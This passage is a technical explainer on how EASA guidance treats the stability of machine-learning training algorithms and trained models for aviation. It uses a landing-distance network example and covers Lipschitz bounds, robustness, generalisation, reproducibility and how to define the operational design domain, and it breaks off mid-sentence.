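# Stability of learning algorithms and trained models across the operational design domain

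## What stability means and who asks for it

In machine learning, stability means that a small change in input causes only a small change in output. The term applies both to a learning algorithm, which takes training data and produces a model, and to the trained model, which takes an input such as a sensor reading or an image and produces an answer. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which approves aircraft and aviation equipment in the EU, expects developers to examine the stability of both before a machine-learning component enters service, and to examine the model's stability under every condition it is meant to handle.

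### Training, the model and the operational design domain

An invented but ordinary example is a small neural network that estimates how much runway an aircraft will need to land and stop. Its inputs include the aircraft's mass and approach speed, the wind along the runway and the depth of water on the surface. Its output is a distance in metres.

The learning algorithm, not an engineer, determines the formula that connects the landing conditions to the distance the aircraft needs. The network is a long chain of multiplications and additions with simple nonlinear functions between them, and thousands of adjustable numbers, the weights, determine what it computes. Developers gather a training set of landings, each with its conditions and the distance the aircraft needed. The learning algorithm starts from random weights, runs the landings through the network, combines the errors into one number,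 the loss, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. After many thousands of repetitions, the developers freeze the weights. The result is the trained model, a fixed function f that gives one distance for each set of conditions.

The learning algorithm A is also a function. It takes a training set S and a random seed r (the number that fixes the random starting weights) and returns the trained model f = A(S, r), which is itself a function. Much of the confusion about stability comes from mixing up these two functions.

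The landing network will return a distance for any numerical input, even a negative mass, so its developers have to state the conditions it is designed for. This statement is the operational design domain (ODD), which gives the operating parameters and their ranges, distributions and dependencies. For example, a range would be the masses at which this aircraft type may land, and a distribution would show that most landings take place on dry runways. A dependency would show that heavier aircraft approach faster, so a very heavy aircraft approaching very slowly is outside the ODD even if its mass and speed are each within range. Dependencies are easy to forget, but they matter when checking stability because a test that changes only one input can leave the ODD.

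### The two definitions

A learning algorithm is stable if a small change in the training data, or in another training choice such as the random seed, causes only a small change in the model it produces. Let S′ be the training set S with one landing replaced by another. The algorithm is stable if A(S, r) and A(S′, r) are nearly the same function.

Whether two models are "nearly the same" depends on the measure. One can compare their outputs at the worst point of the ODD or on average across it, or compare their errors instead. Two models that differ greatly in one rare combination of mass and weather, and agree everywhere else, are far apart by the worst-point measure but almost identical by the average. A claim that an algorithm "is stable" therefore means little until its author names the measure.

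A trained model is stable if its output changes by less than some tolerance ε whenever its input changes by less than some amount δ. In symbols, for all inputs x and x′ in the ODD:

‖x′ − x‖ < δ ⟹ ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ < ε

The double bars stand for the size of a change. For a single output in metres, that is the difference between the two values. For an input that combines quantities in kilograms, knots and millimetres, somebody has to decide how to put them on a common scale, and whether the model counts as stable can depend on that decision.

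The formula resembles the definition of continuity in calculus, but it states a different requirement. Continuity requires that for every ε, however small, some δ exists that makes the implication hold. Stability fixes both numbers in advance, on engineering grounds, and requires the implication to hold for that one pair. The common kinds of neural network are continuous functions, but that doesn't guarantee stability, because a continuous function can still change by more than ε within a distance of δ.

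Because the claim must hold for all inputs in the ODD, a single pair less than δ apart with outputs ε or more apart refutes it, and even a million pairs without such a failure are not enough to prove it.

A single number summarises how steeply a function can climb. The Lipschitz constant L of f over a region is the largest ratio of output change to input change that any two points of the region show (strictly, the smallest number that no such ratio exceeds), which gives

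‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ L‖x′ − x‖

An input change of at most δ therefore changes the output by at most Lδ. Showing that Lδ is no greater than ε proves that the model is stable over the region, without testing pairs of points.

The function f(x) = x², for x between 0 and 3, shows how the constant L behaves. The ratio of output change to input change between two points x and x′ is x + x′, which approaches 6 near the top of the range, so L = 6. With δ = 0.1, the bound on the output change is 0.6. This is almost exact at the top of the range, where the true worst case, a step from 2.9 to 3, changes the output by 0.59, but very loose at the bottom, where a step from 0 to 0.1 changes it by 0.01. A single constant for a whole ODD is set by the steepest part and overstates the change everywhere else. Restricting the same function to the range from 0 to 1 lowers L to 2.

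A small, finite Lipschitz constant L is sufficient for stability and convenient, but the definition does not require one. The square root of x, for x between 0 and 1, has no finite L because its slope grows without bound as x approaches 0. It still meets the definition with δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, because an input change of less than 0.01 always changes the output by less than 0.1.

For a model that outputs a category, such as "runway" or "no runway", stability means that a small change in the input does not change the answer. But if both answers occur in the ODD, and an image of one kind can be turned gradually into an image of the other without leaving the ODD, the answer has to change somewhere along the way. At that point the formula, read literally, fails for any δ, however good the model is. Developers of such models therefore have to apply the definition to the underlying score, which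 varies gradually, or state which band around the boundary between the two answers they exempt.

### Why neither kind implies the other

Two constructed cases show that a steady training process can produce an unsteady model, and that a smooth model can come from an unsteady process.

For the first, suppose an algorithm discards its training data and always returns the same jagged function. The function cuts the input range into strips of equal width w and gives 0 on the first strip, 1 on the second, 0 on the third, and so on. The learning algorithm is perfectly stable, because replacing any or all of the examples or changing the seed leaves the resulting model unchanged. But if w is smaller than δ, the model is unstable. From any input x, a step of exactly w lands in a neighbouring strip, where the output differs by 1, so the model fails at every point of its domain for any tolerance below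 1.

The second algorithm looks at only one training example, say the first, and returns a constant function equal to that example's label, 0 or 1. Each of these models is perfectly stable. Its output is the same for every input, so its Lipschitz constant is zero and it passes for every choice of δ and ε. But if that one label among a hundred thousand changes, the new model disagrees with the old one on every possible input, by the full width of the output range.

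Both algorithms are useless, but the same independence appears in milder form in ordinary practice. A nearest-neighbour model answers each query with the recorded value of the most similar training example. Removing one example from a large training set changes the answers only for queries that had it as their nearest example, so the algorithm is fairly stable on the average measure. The model's output still jumps wherever the nearest example changes. Conversely, a straight line fitted to a handful of landings is as smooth as a model can be, but one mistyped distance at the far end of the range can tilt the whole line.

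A developer therefore can't use evidence that the learning algorithm is stable to show that the trained model is stable, or vice versa. Retraining a network fifty times could produce nearly identical models whose outputs all change sharply after the same small change in input. Testing one frozen model at a million points doesn't show what the next training run would have produced.

Even if the one frozen model that flies passes its checks, a regulator has reason to care about the other models that training might have produced. According to EASA, managing the perturbations that could lead to a different model helps demonstrate that the learning process is repeatable. Stability also matters during development, because a shortfall found in verification can send the team back to correct the data and train again. If the algorithm is unstable, a small correction to the data may produce a model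 that behaves quite differently, and most of what the team had learned about the old one is then of little use.

### What EASA asks for

The fullest published statement of these demands is *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, Issue 02 of EASA's Concept Paper, published in 2024. Level 1 systems assist a human, and Level 2 systems team up with one. The paper consists of numbered objectives, most followed by "anticipated means of compliance", which are EASA's suggestions for how a developer might meet them. Five objectives deal directly with stability.

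| Objective | What stability concerns | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| LM-02 | The requirements | Record, as part of planning, the metrics for the model's stability and the acceptable level of each |
| LM-11 | The learning algorithm | Provide an analysis of its stability |
| LM-12 | The trained model | Verify its stability over the whole ODD and document the result |
| LM-16 | The evidence on the trained model | Confirm that verification is complete, including coverage of the whole ODD for stability |
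| IMP-09 | The inference model | Verify stability again, throughout the ODD, and document the result |

The inference model in the last row is the trained model converted to run on its target hardware. A neighbouring objective, LM-13, covers robustness in adverse conditions.

EASA distinguishes the two kinds of stability by when the disturbance occurs. LM-11 covers disturbances during development, such as replaced data points, added noise and labelling errors. The means of compliance, which draw on a 2020 report by EASA and the company Daedalean, also mention random initialisation, the optimisation method and the tuning of hyperparameters (settings that people choose before training, such as the size of each weight adjustment). LM-12 and IMP-09 cover disturbances during operation, such as sensor noise.

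None of these objectives contains a number. Under LM-02 the applicant defines the acceptable levels, and EASA says only that they generally depend on the use case and that the perturbation should be representative of the ODD. This is reasonable for a document that covers both landing aids and corrosion inspection, but it means that applicants set the criteria they are tested against. A reviewer assessing a claim of stability should therefore read the planning documents, where the applicant justifies δ and ε, before the test results.

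In its two central objectives, EASA asks for a verification of the trained model's stability but only an analysis of the learning algorithm's. A verification implies a requirement and a verdict on whether it is met. Under LM-02, the metrics that need acceptable levels include those for model robustness and stability. The list is explicitly open-ended, so an applicant may also set a limit for the algorithm, and would be wise to. But LM-11 does not require applicants to state in advance how much variation between training runs would be too much.

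The text is most demanding about coverage. Under LM-12, verification should include nominal (ordinary) cases, singular points, edge cases and corner cases. An edge case is rare on one parameter of the ODD, such as a landing very close to the maximum permitted mass. A corner case is rare on two or more parameters at once, such as a landing at that mass with a tailwind and a wet runway. A singular point is an input at which a function is not well behaved, for example because it jumps or has no derivative. The correct landing distance could itself jump if the performance rules apply a larger margin once the water on the runway passes a certain depth. A model that reproduces this jump will fail a strict stability check at that depth, and could pass only by wrongly smoothing the jump out. EASA does not say how to resolve this conflict.

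LM-16 then calls for confirmation that the stability evidence covers the whole ODD. For performance, the same objective calls only for coverage of all pairs of ODD parameters, which a finite set of tests can achieve by including the combinations for each pair. With continuous parameters, the whole ODD contains infinitely many points, and EASA does not specify what density of testing, or what kind of mathematical argument, would count as covering it. IMP-12, the parallel confirmation for the inference side, repeats the item on pairs but omits the one on stability, so IMP-09 is the only objective that calls for full stability coverage of the model that runs on the aircraft.

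The stability work a project requires depends on its assurance level, a grade that rises with the harm a failure could cause. Aircraft systems and air traffic services use different scales. The wording of LM-11, LM-12 and IMP-09 is the same at every level, but Chapter D of the Concept Paper, on proportionality, adjusts the set of objectives to the risk. A developer therefore has to settle the assurance level first, then look up each stability objective in the chapter's risk-based levelling before planning any work on it. Outside that chapter, EASA restricts its guidance for unsupervised learning, where the examples carry no correct answers, to items at low assurance levels for now (D on the aircraft hardware and software scale, 4 on the air traffic software scale), partly because generalisation is harder to demonstrate for this kind of learning.

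EASA also requires the applicant to confirm that the system is not capable of online learning, meaning that it does not keep adjusting its weights in operation, and states that it will not accept applications involving online learning at this stage. This exclusion helps keep the stability objectives manageable, because LM-12 and IMP-09 presuppose one fixed function that a team can take time to examine. If the weights changed during flight, each change would create a new, unverified function, and the stability of the learning algorithm, which is now a development concern, would directly affect flight safety.

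### The state of the rules in October 2026

Issue 02 is not law, and EASA writes that it is not yet "definitive or detailed guidance". EASA expects to apply the material to individual projects through means such as a Certification Review Item, a document that records how an applicant will settle a particular certification question. Binding rules are to come from rulemaking task RMT.0742. Its terms of reference, EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, base the work on Issue 02 and divide it into a general framework, generic means of compliance and guidance, followed by adaptations for airworthiness, air traffic management and the other branches of aviation.

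The first product was Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, a draft that EASA opened to public comment in November 2025. It proposes detailed specifications on the trustworthiness of AI, in response to the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act. The stability objectives do not derive from that Act. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* dates Issue 02 to 6 March 2024, before the Act entered into force on 1 August of that year. The Act's nearest heading to stability is "accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity".

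EASA's own summaries of the NPA do not say whether the new specifications will keep the stability objectives unchanged, merge them or reword them. The terms of reference make some continuity likely. *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, from the drone blog 120magl and so a weak authority, reports that the draft excludes online learning, as Issue 02 does, and also systems whose failure could be catastrophic. These exclusions limit the draft's scope but do not show how it treats stability. The final text may not keep the numbers LM-11 and LM-12 or the separation between them.

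According to the blog, the comment period ran until 10 February 2026. No rule had been adopted by September, when EASA (2026) still described the NPA as a proposal in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) had reported that a second notice would come in 2026, but the conference paper's list of recent work does not include one. The paper also suggests questions that authorities might ask applicants, and those under assurance concern performance, generalisation and robustness. The word stability does not occur. This suggests that stability is the part of the framework most likely to be absorbed into a related term, although a four-page overview is too little evidence to infer a change of policy.

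On 3 June 2026, EASA published a Proposed Issue 03 of its exploratory Concept Paper. According to EASA (2026), it extends the scope to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), symbolic AI and Level 3 systems, which operate with a remote human or none. Comments were due by 12 August. According to an unsigned essay, mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), the opening chapters treat the ODD as a "proxy" for tracing behaviour back to written requirements, which is not possible with a learned model. If that is accurate, checking a model against a declared domain has become more important. The essay covers only those chapters, not the stability objectives.

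Industry is also writing its own standard. Since 2019, a joint committee of EUROCAE, the European body for aviation equipment standards, and SAE International, its American counterpart, has been working on a document numbered ED-324 by EUROCAE and ARP6983 by SAE. It is due to cover development and assurance practice for aeronautical systems that contain machine learning. A draft went out for comment in August 2025, as EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) announced. The committee's target for publication was then June 2026, according to its slides from the same month, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). That date has passed. EUROCAE's annual report (2026) counted ED-324 among the standards still under development, and the working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, lists it as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. Separate reports with supporting information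 and use cases are due by the middle of 2027. The standard's requirements on stability are not settled until it is published, so a developer who plans around the 2025 draft takes a risk.

The committee presented those slides at a meeting of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance sets out principles rather than a list of objectives like EASA's. It distinguishes "learned" systems, which are frozen before use, from "learning" systems, which keep changing, a distinction close to EASA's position on online learning. The FAA works case by case, applying the existing airworthiness rules and agreeing with each applicant what additional evidence the machine-learning part needs. It has no equivalent of LM-12, so stability is discussed if the FAA or the applicant raises it. Until its rules are final, EASA also has to bring its objectives into each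 project separately, but its numbered list lets European applicants know beforehand what the agency is likely to ask.

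## How stability differs from robustness, generalisation and reproducibility

Much of the guidance on machine learning mentions robustness and generalisation but not stability, as if the terms were interchangeable. They differ in what varies, what has to stay the same, and where.

| Property | What varies | What has to stay the same | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of the learning algorithm | The training data or another training choice, slightly | The resulting model | Across training runs |
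| Stability of the trained model | The input, by less than δ | The output, to within ε | At every point of the ODD |
| Robustness | The operating conditions, including adverse ones | The required performance | In rare conditions inside the ODD, and for some inputs outside it |
| Generalisation | The examples, from those used in training to new ones | The size of the error | On average, over the distribution the training data came from |
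| Reproducibility | Nothing | The resulting model | In a repeat of one recorded training run |

A stability check compares a model's outputs with each other, or with those of another model from the same training process, whereas robustness and generalisation tests compare them with the correct answer. A developer can therefore check the stability of a network that predicts landing distance by inventing a million landings, changing the wind slightly in each and comparing the network's two outputs, without knowing any of the true distances. A robustness test on the same landings needs the true distances, which are expensive to obtain for rare conditions.

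### Stability and correctness

A network that returns 1,500 metres for every landing is perfectly stable, as any constant function is, but it is wrong for nearly every landing and dangerously wrong for a heavy aircraft on a wet runway. A more realistic failure is a network that has learned to ignore water depth. Errors in the water sensor don't change its output, so it does very well in a stability test on that sensor, but it underestimates the distance on every wet runway. A stability result far better than the tolerance is therefore a reason to check that the model still responds to the inputs that matter.

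A model can also stay within its error limit while its output is unstable. Suppose a model estimates an aircraft's height from camera images and must be correct to within 10 metres. At a true height of 300 metres it gives 291. Half a second later, at 299 metres, it gives 308. Both errors are 9 metres, so the model meets its limit, but its output has risen by 17 metres while the aircraft descended by 1. Someone glancing at a display might not mind, but a system that calculates the rate of descent from successive heights would register a climb of 34 metres per second.

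The two properties do constrain each other. Let g(x) be the correct answer, E the error limit, and c the most that the correct answer changes when the input changes by less than δ. If the model keeps to its error limit everywhere, then

‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ ‖f(x′) − g(x′)‖ + ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖ + ‖g(x) − f(x)‖ ≤ 2E + c

In the height example, with c = 1 metre, the output can change by at most 21 metres, so any tolerance ε below 21 metres adds a requirement beyond accuracy. By the same reasoning, if a stable model's error at a tested input x is e, its error at any untested input within δ of x is less than e + ε + c. Stability thus extends an accuracy measurement from tested inputs to nearby ones, but only if somebody has measured the accuracy first.

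### Robustness in adverse conditions

EASA defines robustness as a system's ability to maintain its level of performance under all foreseeable conditions. For machine-learning components it splits the robustness objectives into two groups, generalisation and robustness in adverse conditions. Objective LM-13 covers adverse conditions, and the suggested means of compliance call for several kinds of test case:

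- singular points, edge cases and corner cases inside the ODD, such as snow or fog for a system that uses a camera;
- out-of-distribution inputs, meaning data from a different distribution than the training set, perhaps because someone collected them at another time or in another place;
- adversarial cases, which do not come from the requirements but may still upset the component's expected behaviour.

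EASA suggests that developers use optimisation tools to find adversarial cases, as an attacker would, and then retrain the model with those cases added to its data. IMP-10, the matching objective for the inference model, also lists edge cases, corner cases and out-of-distribution inputs, but not singular points or adversarial cases.

LM-12, the objective on the trained model's stability, also covers singular points, edge cases and corner cases. Its list differs from LM-13's only in adding nominal cases and omitting out-of-distribution and adversarial inputs. EASA does not explain the overlap, but the most sensible reading is that developers should check the same cases for different faults. For a landing near maximum mass, with a tailwind, on a wet runway, the developer tests for LM-13 by comparing the network's output with the correct distance. To test for LM-12, the developer changes the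 mass and the wind a little and compares the outputs with one another. A network whose answers are 300 metres too short throughout that region can pass LM-12, but it fails LM-13. If the answers instead scatter within the error limit, the network can fail LM-12 and still pass LM-13.

One collection of rare landings can therefore serve both objectives, but only with two sets of comparisons and two pass criteria. This is easy to overlook because the planning objective LM-02 lists robustness and stability metrics as a single item. A reviewer who finds one criterion for both should ask which property it measures. The objectives can conflict at a singular point, such as the water depth where the correct landing distance jumps, because an accurate model's output must jump there too.

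### Six cases

A camera-based landing aid that detects runways can meet disturbances of every kind, and some of them are harder to classify than they look.

**Sensor noise**, EASA's example under LM-12, concerns the trained model's stability. Slight variations in pixel brightness from frame to frame should hardly change the output. If the camera is failing and the noise exceeds anything the developers anticipated, the relevant property is instead robustness or resilience, which EASA defines as the ability to continue operating after an error or fault.

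**Fog inside the ODD** is a matter of robustness. Fog alters most of the image, so a foggy image and a clear image of the same runway will normally be much more than δ apart. The model must still perform as required in fog, but its scores for the two images can differ. Stability also applies within the fog, since two nearly identical foggy images should receive nearly identical scores.

**Snow outside the ODD** also belongs under robustness, but the pass criterion is less obvious because the developer has promised no performance there. One useful test is whether the rest of the system handles it. ECSS's *Machine learning handbook* (2024), which European space agencies and industry wrote for their own projects, describes system-level out-of-distribution tests that show whether backup systems respond correctly. Whether snow is outside the ODD depends on how the ODD is declared, and EASA's example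 puts snow inside it. A snowy runway can also be inside the ODD but out of distribution, if the ODD includes snow and the training images contain none.

**An adversarial patch**, a pattern that someone places in view to mislead the model, is a robustness problem. EASA classes such attacks as evasion and gives the example of images projected on a runway, which could make a landing aid warn of an object. A patch changes a few pixels a great deal, so whether it stays within δ depends on how the developer measures the size of a change, and a model that passes its stability check may still be misled. A faint pattern spread over the whole image and smaller than δ falls under the stability formula, which covers every small change whatever its cause.

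Researchers disagree about how much aviation should worry about attackers. Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues (2023), in *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems*, consider it impossible for an adversary to alter large parts of what a camera sees across open airspace. That is plausible for a system that looks for other aircraft, but the attack in EASA's example requires only a projector and a runway. Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, also think such interference unlikely, but note that small input variations occur in normal operation too. Stability is therefore worth verifying separately, even if nobody ever attacks the system.

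The effect of **a changed random seed** falls under the stability of the learning algorithm (LM-11). The training data and operating conditions stay the same, and only the resulting model can differ.

**A mislabelled training batch**, for instance some taxiways labelled as runways, also comes under LM-11. Asking whether the algorithm is stable only makes sense if the batch is small, because even a good algorithm will produce a different model if a third of all labels are wrong. If someone mislabelled the images on purpose, EASA calls this poisoning, and it is also an information security issue. Stability limits the damage from a few bad labels, but the developer still has to find and correct them.

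### Generalisation and reproducibility

EASA defines generalisation as the ability of a learning algorithm to produce models that perform well on unseen data from the same distribution as the training set. It is usually measured with averages, which a rare failure may barely change. Suppose the landing network's output drops by 600 metres in a narrow band of conditions that occurs in one landing in 100,000. The drop would add 0.006 metres to the average error, and a test set of 10,000 landings would probably contain no example of it. The network would fail a stability check at the edge of the band, but only if the developers thought to test there. Gariel and colleagues accordingly set separate requirements for generalisability, which is accuracy in scenarios that training did not include, and stability, which is consistent behaviour in similar situations.

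A poor model can also have a small generalisation gap. The network that always answers 1,500 metres makes about the same large error on its training data as in operation, so its gap is close to zero. The gap is closely linked mathematically to the stability of the learning algorithm, and theorists use this link to derive bounds.

In the strict sense, reproducibility means that repeating a training run gives the same model. ECSS warns that the same training process on the same data can give a different result each time, because the optimisation methods are partly random. To make a run repeatable, Durand and colleagues recommend recording the data and labels, the model's architecture and hyperparameters, the initial weights, the random seeds, and the training hardware and software with their versions.

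Reproducing a training run exactly is not evidence that the algorithm is stable. The repeat run computes A(S, r) again, with the same algorithm A, training set S and seed r, whereas stability concerns how much the model changes when S or r changes. An algorithm can return identical weights every time it runs with one seed and a very different model with another. Stability doesn't guarantee exact reproducibility either. A team that has lost its seed can't recreate its model exactly, but retraining with a stable algorithm will produce one that behaves nearly the same.

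EASA also uses "reproducibility" more loosely. Under objective LM-07-SL, for supervised learning, the applicant provides evidence that the training process is reproducible. EASA suggests doing this by choosing a model family simple enough to avoid high variance, which it defines as error from sensitivity to small fluctuations in the training set. Reproducibility in this sense is very nearly the same as stability of the learning algorithm, so an applicant can reasonably use much of the same analysis for LM-07-SL and LM-11. The strict sense seems to fit better under CM-01, where reproducibility is one of the principles for managing records and versions.

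Researchers also use reproducibility in an even broader sense, to mean that another team can confirm a finding with its own data. Instability directly harms this kind of reproducibility, since two teams with slightly different samples may end up with models that disagree. Sun's Purdue University thesis, *Stability of machine learning algorithms*, argues that unstable predictions can damage the reproducibility of scientific conclusions.

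There is also disagreement about how much of the training history a certification authority needs. Durand and colleagues argue that the finished model and the dataset reserved for certification are enough, because the tests examine that model and the same data could have produced many others. This argument is persuasive for a frozen model in operation, but less so for a project that expects to correct its data and retrain.

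Determinism is a weaker property than any of these. A system is deterministic if identical inputs give identical outputs, and most networks are deterministic once their weights are fixed. The unstable function that alternates between 0 and 1 on narrow strips of input is also deterministic. ECSS notes that trained models are still often called "stochastic" because people are uncertain what the output will be for a new input.

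### The same properties under other names

Outside EASA's Concept Paper, "robustness" often means what EASA calls stability. For example, Durand and colleagues use the word when they summarise EASA's 2020 report with Daedalean, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks* (CoDANN). They call the property that concerns changes in training data "algorithm robustness" and the one that concerns changes in input "model robustness".

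Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning*, likewise put disturbances during design and during operation under robustness. They then focus on "adversarial robustness", which they define as giving the same outputs for some variation of the inputs within a region. Despite its name, this definition doesn't involve an adversary, and it closely resembles EASA's stability of the trained model. But the abnormal inputs they want to cover include corner cases and sensor malfunctions, some of which EASA would place under LM-13.

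The ECSS handbook distinguishes local robustness, meaning equivalent responses to similar inputs, from global robustness, the ability to perform the intended function when inputs are abnormal or unknown. Local robustness corresponds to EASA's model stability, and global robustness roughly to EASA's robustness in adverse conditions. The handbook is not fully consistent. Its glossary also describes robustness as producing "expected outputs" while the input varies within a region, which makes correctness part of the definition. Its discussion of formal methods treats local robustness and model stability as separate properties to analyse, although the handbook's definition of local robustness makes the two hard to distinguish.

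"Global robustness" has another meaning in the research literature. Gariel and colleagues report that Katz and colleagues, who worked on proving properties of a collision-avoidance network, call a model locally robust if adversarial changes to one specified input leave the output unchanged, and globally robust if this holds for every possible input. Global robustness in this sense is stability at every input. ECSS uses the same term to mean that a model gives correct answers to unfamiliar inputs, which a proof of stability would not show.

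| Source | Small changes in training | Small changes in input | Adverse or unfamiliar conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA | Stability of the learning algorithm | Stability of the model | Robustness in adverse conditions |
| CoDANN, in the words of Durand and colleagues | Algorithm robustness | Model robustness | – |
| Vidot and colleagues | Robustness | Adversarial robustness | Robustness |
| ECSS | – | Local robustness | Global robustness |
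| Katz and colleagues, as Gariel and colleagues report | – | Local robustness (one input) or global robustness (every input) | – |

A dash means that the definitions compared here supply no separate term.

The title of ISO/IEC 24029, the international series of standards on assessing the robustness of neural networks, adds to the confusion because readers looking for stability have to look under robustness. EASA recognised the problem, and aligning these vocabularies was one of the tasks of the MLEAP research project, which ran from 2022 to 2024 with Airbus Protect, the French testing body LNE and the software company Numalis. EASA's *MLEAP Stakeholders Day #2* (2023) lists the documents to reconcile as the Concept Paper, the CoDANN report and its sequel, and ISO/IEC 24029. EASA's later *IPC Project ForMuLA*, on a joint project with Collins Aerospace, also keeps the two terms apart, listing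 stability and robustness separately among the properties that formal methods can assess.

An applicant who cites a "robustness" result as evidence for LM-12 should therefore quote the definition of robustness used and answer the three questions. If the result compares outputs before and after a small input change, it is evidence of stability, whatever its title. If it reports accuracy on difficult images, it belongs under LM-13.

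### Stability of a feedback loop

In control engineering, stability is a property of a whole feedback loop. A controller measures how far a vehicle is from where it should be and issues a correction, the vehicle moves, and the controller measures again. The loop is stable if the vehicle returns to its equilibrium after a disturbance such as a gust of wind. Stability in this sense concerns the result of many passes round the loop, rather than a single calculation, as it does for a trained model.

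Suppose an aircraft is taxiing slightly off the centreline and each pass of its control loop multiplies the error by 1.1. Two starting errors less than 1 metre apart are less than 1.1 metres apart after one pass, so a single pass meets the stability definition with δ = 1 metre and ε = 1.1 metres. This tolerance is tight, since it lets the difference grow by only 10 centimetres, but the growth compounds. After 20 passes, which take two seconds at ten passes a second, an aircraft that began 1 metre off the centreline is 1.1²⁰ ≈ 6.7 metres off. A loop that multiplied the error by 0.9 would meet the same single-pass definition with the same δ and ε, but would leave the aircraft only 12 centimetres off after 20 passes.

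If L is the Lipschitz constant of one complete pass, n passes multiply a deviation from equilibrium by at most Lⁿ. The deviation therefore shrinks towards zero if L is below 1. If L is above 1, the deviation may grow or shrink, because L is only the largest amplification anywhere in the region.

A complete pass includes the aircraft's response, so a check on the model alone cannot show whether the loop is stable. Suppose each pass multiplies the error by a factor of 1.1 when nobody steers. A model that always commands zero correction has a constant output, so it is stable by EASA's definition, but the aircraft drifts off the taxiway. A model that commands a correction of 0.3 times the error is more sensitive to its input, but it lowers the factor to 0.8 and leaves about 1 per cent of the error after 20 passes.

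ECSS lists verifying the robustness of a closed loop driven by a neural network separately from verifying robustness to input variation. LM-12 does not mention feedback. The natural place to check closed-loop robustness is the fully integrated system, where EASA considers that traditional assurance methods apply. Closed-loop robustness is relevant to any model that steers, but not to the landing-distance network if its estimate does not influence its next input.

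## Setting the perturbation and the tolerated change

Under objective LM-02, the applicant is responsible for choosing values for δ and ε, without which the stability formula cannot be checked. The perturbation size δ comes from the sensors' error data, since it depends on how far the measured input can be from the true one. The tolerance ε comes from the safety assessment, which determines how much the output can change before the operation is affected unacceptably. Both values can vary with the operating conditions, so the applicant starts from the ODD when setting them.

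### Describing the domain

EASA separates the operating conditions of the whole system from the ODD of its machine-learning part, and asks developers to trace the parameters of one to the other (objective DA-03). The ODD usually needs more detail than the system's operating conditions. For a camera system, it may include brightness, contrast and blur from vibration.

In *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023) sort ODD parameters into environmental ones such as wind, operational ones such as altitude, and system health. System health is easy to leave out, but an ODD that includes flight with a degraded airspeed probe needs a larger δ than one that assumes every sensor works.

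Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, describe the ODD in a table adapted from ISO 34503, a standard for automated driving. Each row lists a condition, its values, and whether the ODD includes or excludes it. They add a column for the distribution and another for the sensor that supplies the data, so that the developer knows which sensor's error data to look up. The format treats any condition missing from the table as having no effect, an assumption developers have to validate.

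A simplified version of the landing-distance network shows the whole procedure. The aircraft always has the same mass, lands on a dry runway and brakes at a constant 2 m/s². It touches down at airspeed v into a headwind w, so its speed over the ground is v − w, and the distance it needs to stop is

d = (v − w)²/4 metres

| Parameter | Range | Distribution | Source | Error | Model input? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
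| Airspeed v | 60 to 80 m/s | Even | Airspeed sensor | ±1 m/s | Yes |
| Headwind w | −5 to 15 m/s | Even | Wind sensor | ±1.5 m/s | Yes |
| Runway surface | Dry | – | Airport report | – | No |

A negative headwind is a tailwind. Ground speed ranges from 45 m/s (slowest approach, strongest headwind) to 85 m/s (fastest approach, strongest tailwind), and the true distance from 506 to 1,806 metres.

The runway surface is part of the ODD but not an input, so a stability check cannot perturb it. The surface only limits where the result is valid. Werner and colleagues give the weather in an image as another parameter that the model never receives as a number. Developers still have to record the weather when they collect data to show that the data include the declared conditions.

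The table assumes that airspeed and headwind are independent. Suppose instead that the operator requires an airspeed of at least 65 m/s whenever the headwind exceeds 10 m/s. An approach at 60 m/s into a 15 m/s headwind is then an infeasible corner case, meaning a combination of extremes outside the ODD, and the lowest ground speed rises to 50 m/s. Objective DA-07 calls for specialists to review such dependencies along with the parameters and ranges. An overlooked parameter is harder to deal with. EASA calls data a "novelty" if they lie inside the declared ODD but would lie outside it if the developers had included one more parameter. A landing with worn brakes would be a novelty here, and no stability check over v and w would reveal it.

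### Deriving the domain from recorded data

Experts can usually state ranges, but dependencies between many parameters are difficult to write down in advance. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, therefore construct the ODD from recorded operating conditions. Each record i contributes a bell-shaped score αᵢ(x), which is 1 at the record and falls towards 0 with distance. The scores combine as

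α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x))(1 − α₂(x)) … (1 − α_N(x))

so two records that each give a point 0.5 together give it 0.75. A point belongs to the ODD if its combined score reaches a threshold, which the method sets using held-back records so that only a chosen share of genuine conditions falls outside. If developers also supply conditions known to be outside, the method narrows the nearby bells until the scores there are low.

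A common alternative is the convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains every record. It also includes the gaps between records, even where these contain impossible or unsafe combinations of values. Christensen and colleagues compared the two on data for a vertical collision-avoidance system, after cutting a region out of the domain. The hull wrongly accepted 55 per cent of test points from that region, while their method accepted 4 per cent. When they supplied records from the region as counterexamples, their method accepted about 0.5 per cent.

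The method can leave out large parts of the ODD. With the threshold set to exclude 10 per cent of genuine records, it recognised only 59 per cent of the test points inside the vertical system's known ODD, and 46 per cent for the horizontal system, because the recorded flights did not cover large parts of either. This matters for stability because the missing regions are the rare ones, where a model is most likely to go wrong, and a model can more easily pass a test over a smaller ODD. Christensen and colleagues warn that the result reflects where data are dense, not which conditions are safe, and they intend it to support expert definitions. The sensible use is to compare the inferred ODD with the expert definition and investigate each region where they disagree.

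### Taking δ from sensor errors

Objective DA-04 already requires developers to specify the accuracy and resolution of the data for each ODD parameter, and the accuracy figure is the natural starting point for δ. Since the inputs have different errors, it helps to divide each change by the error of its sensor and take the larger result:

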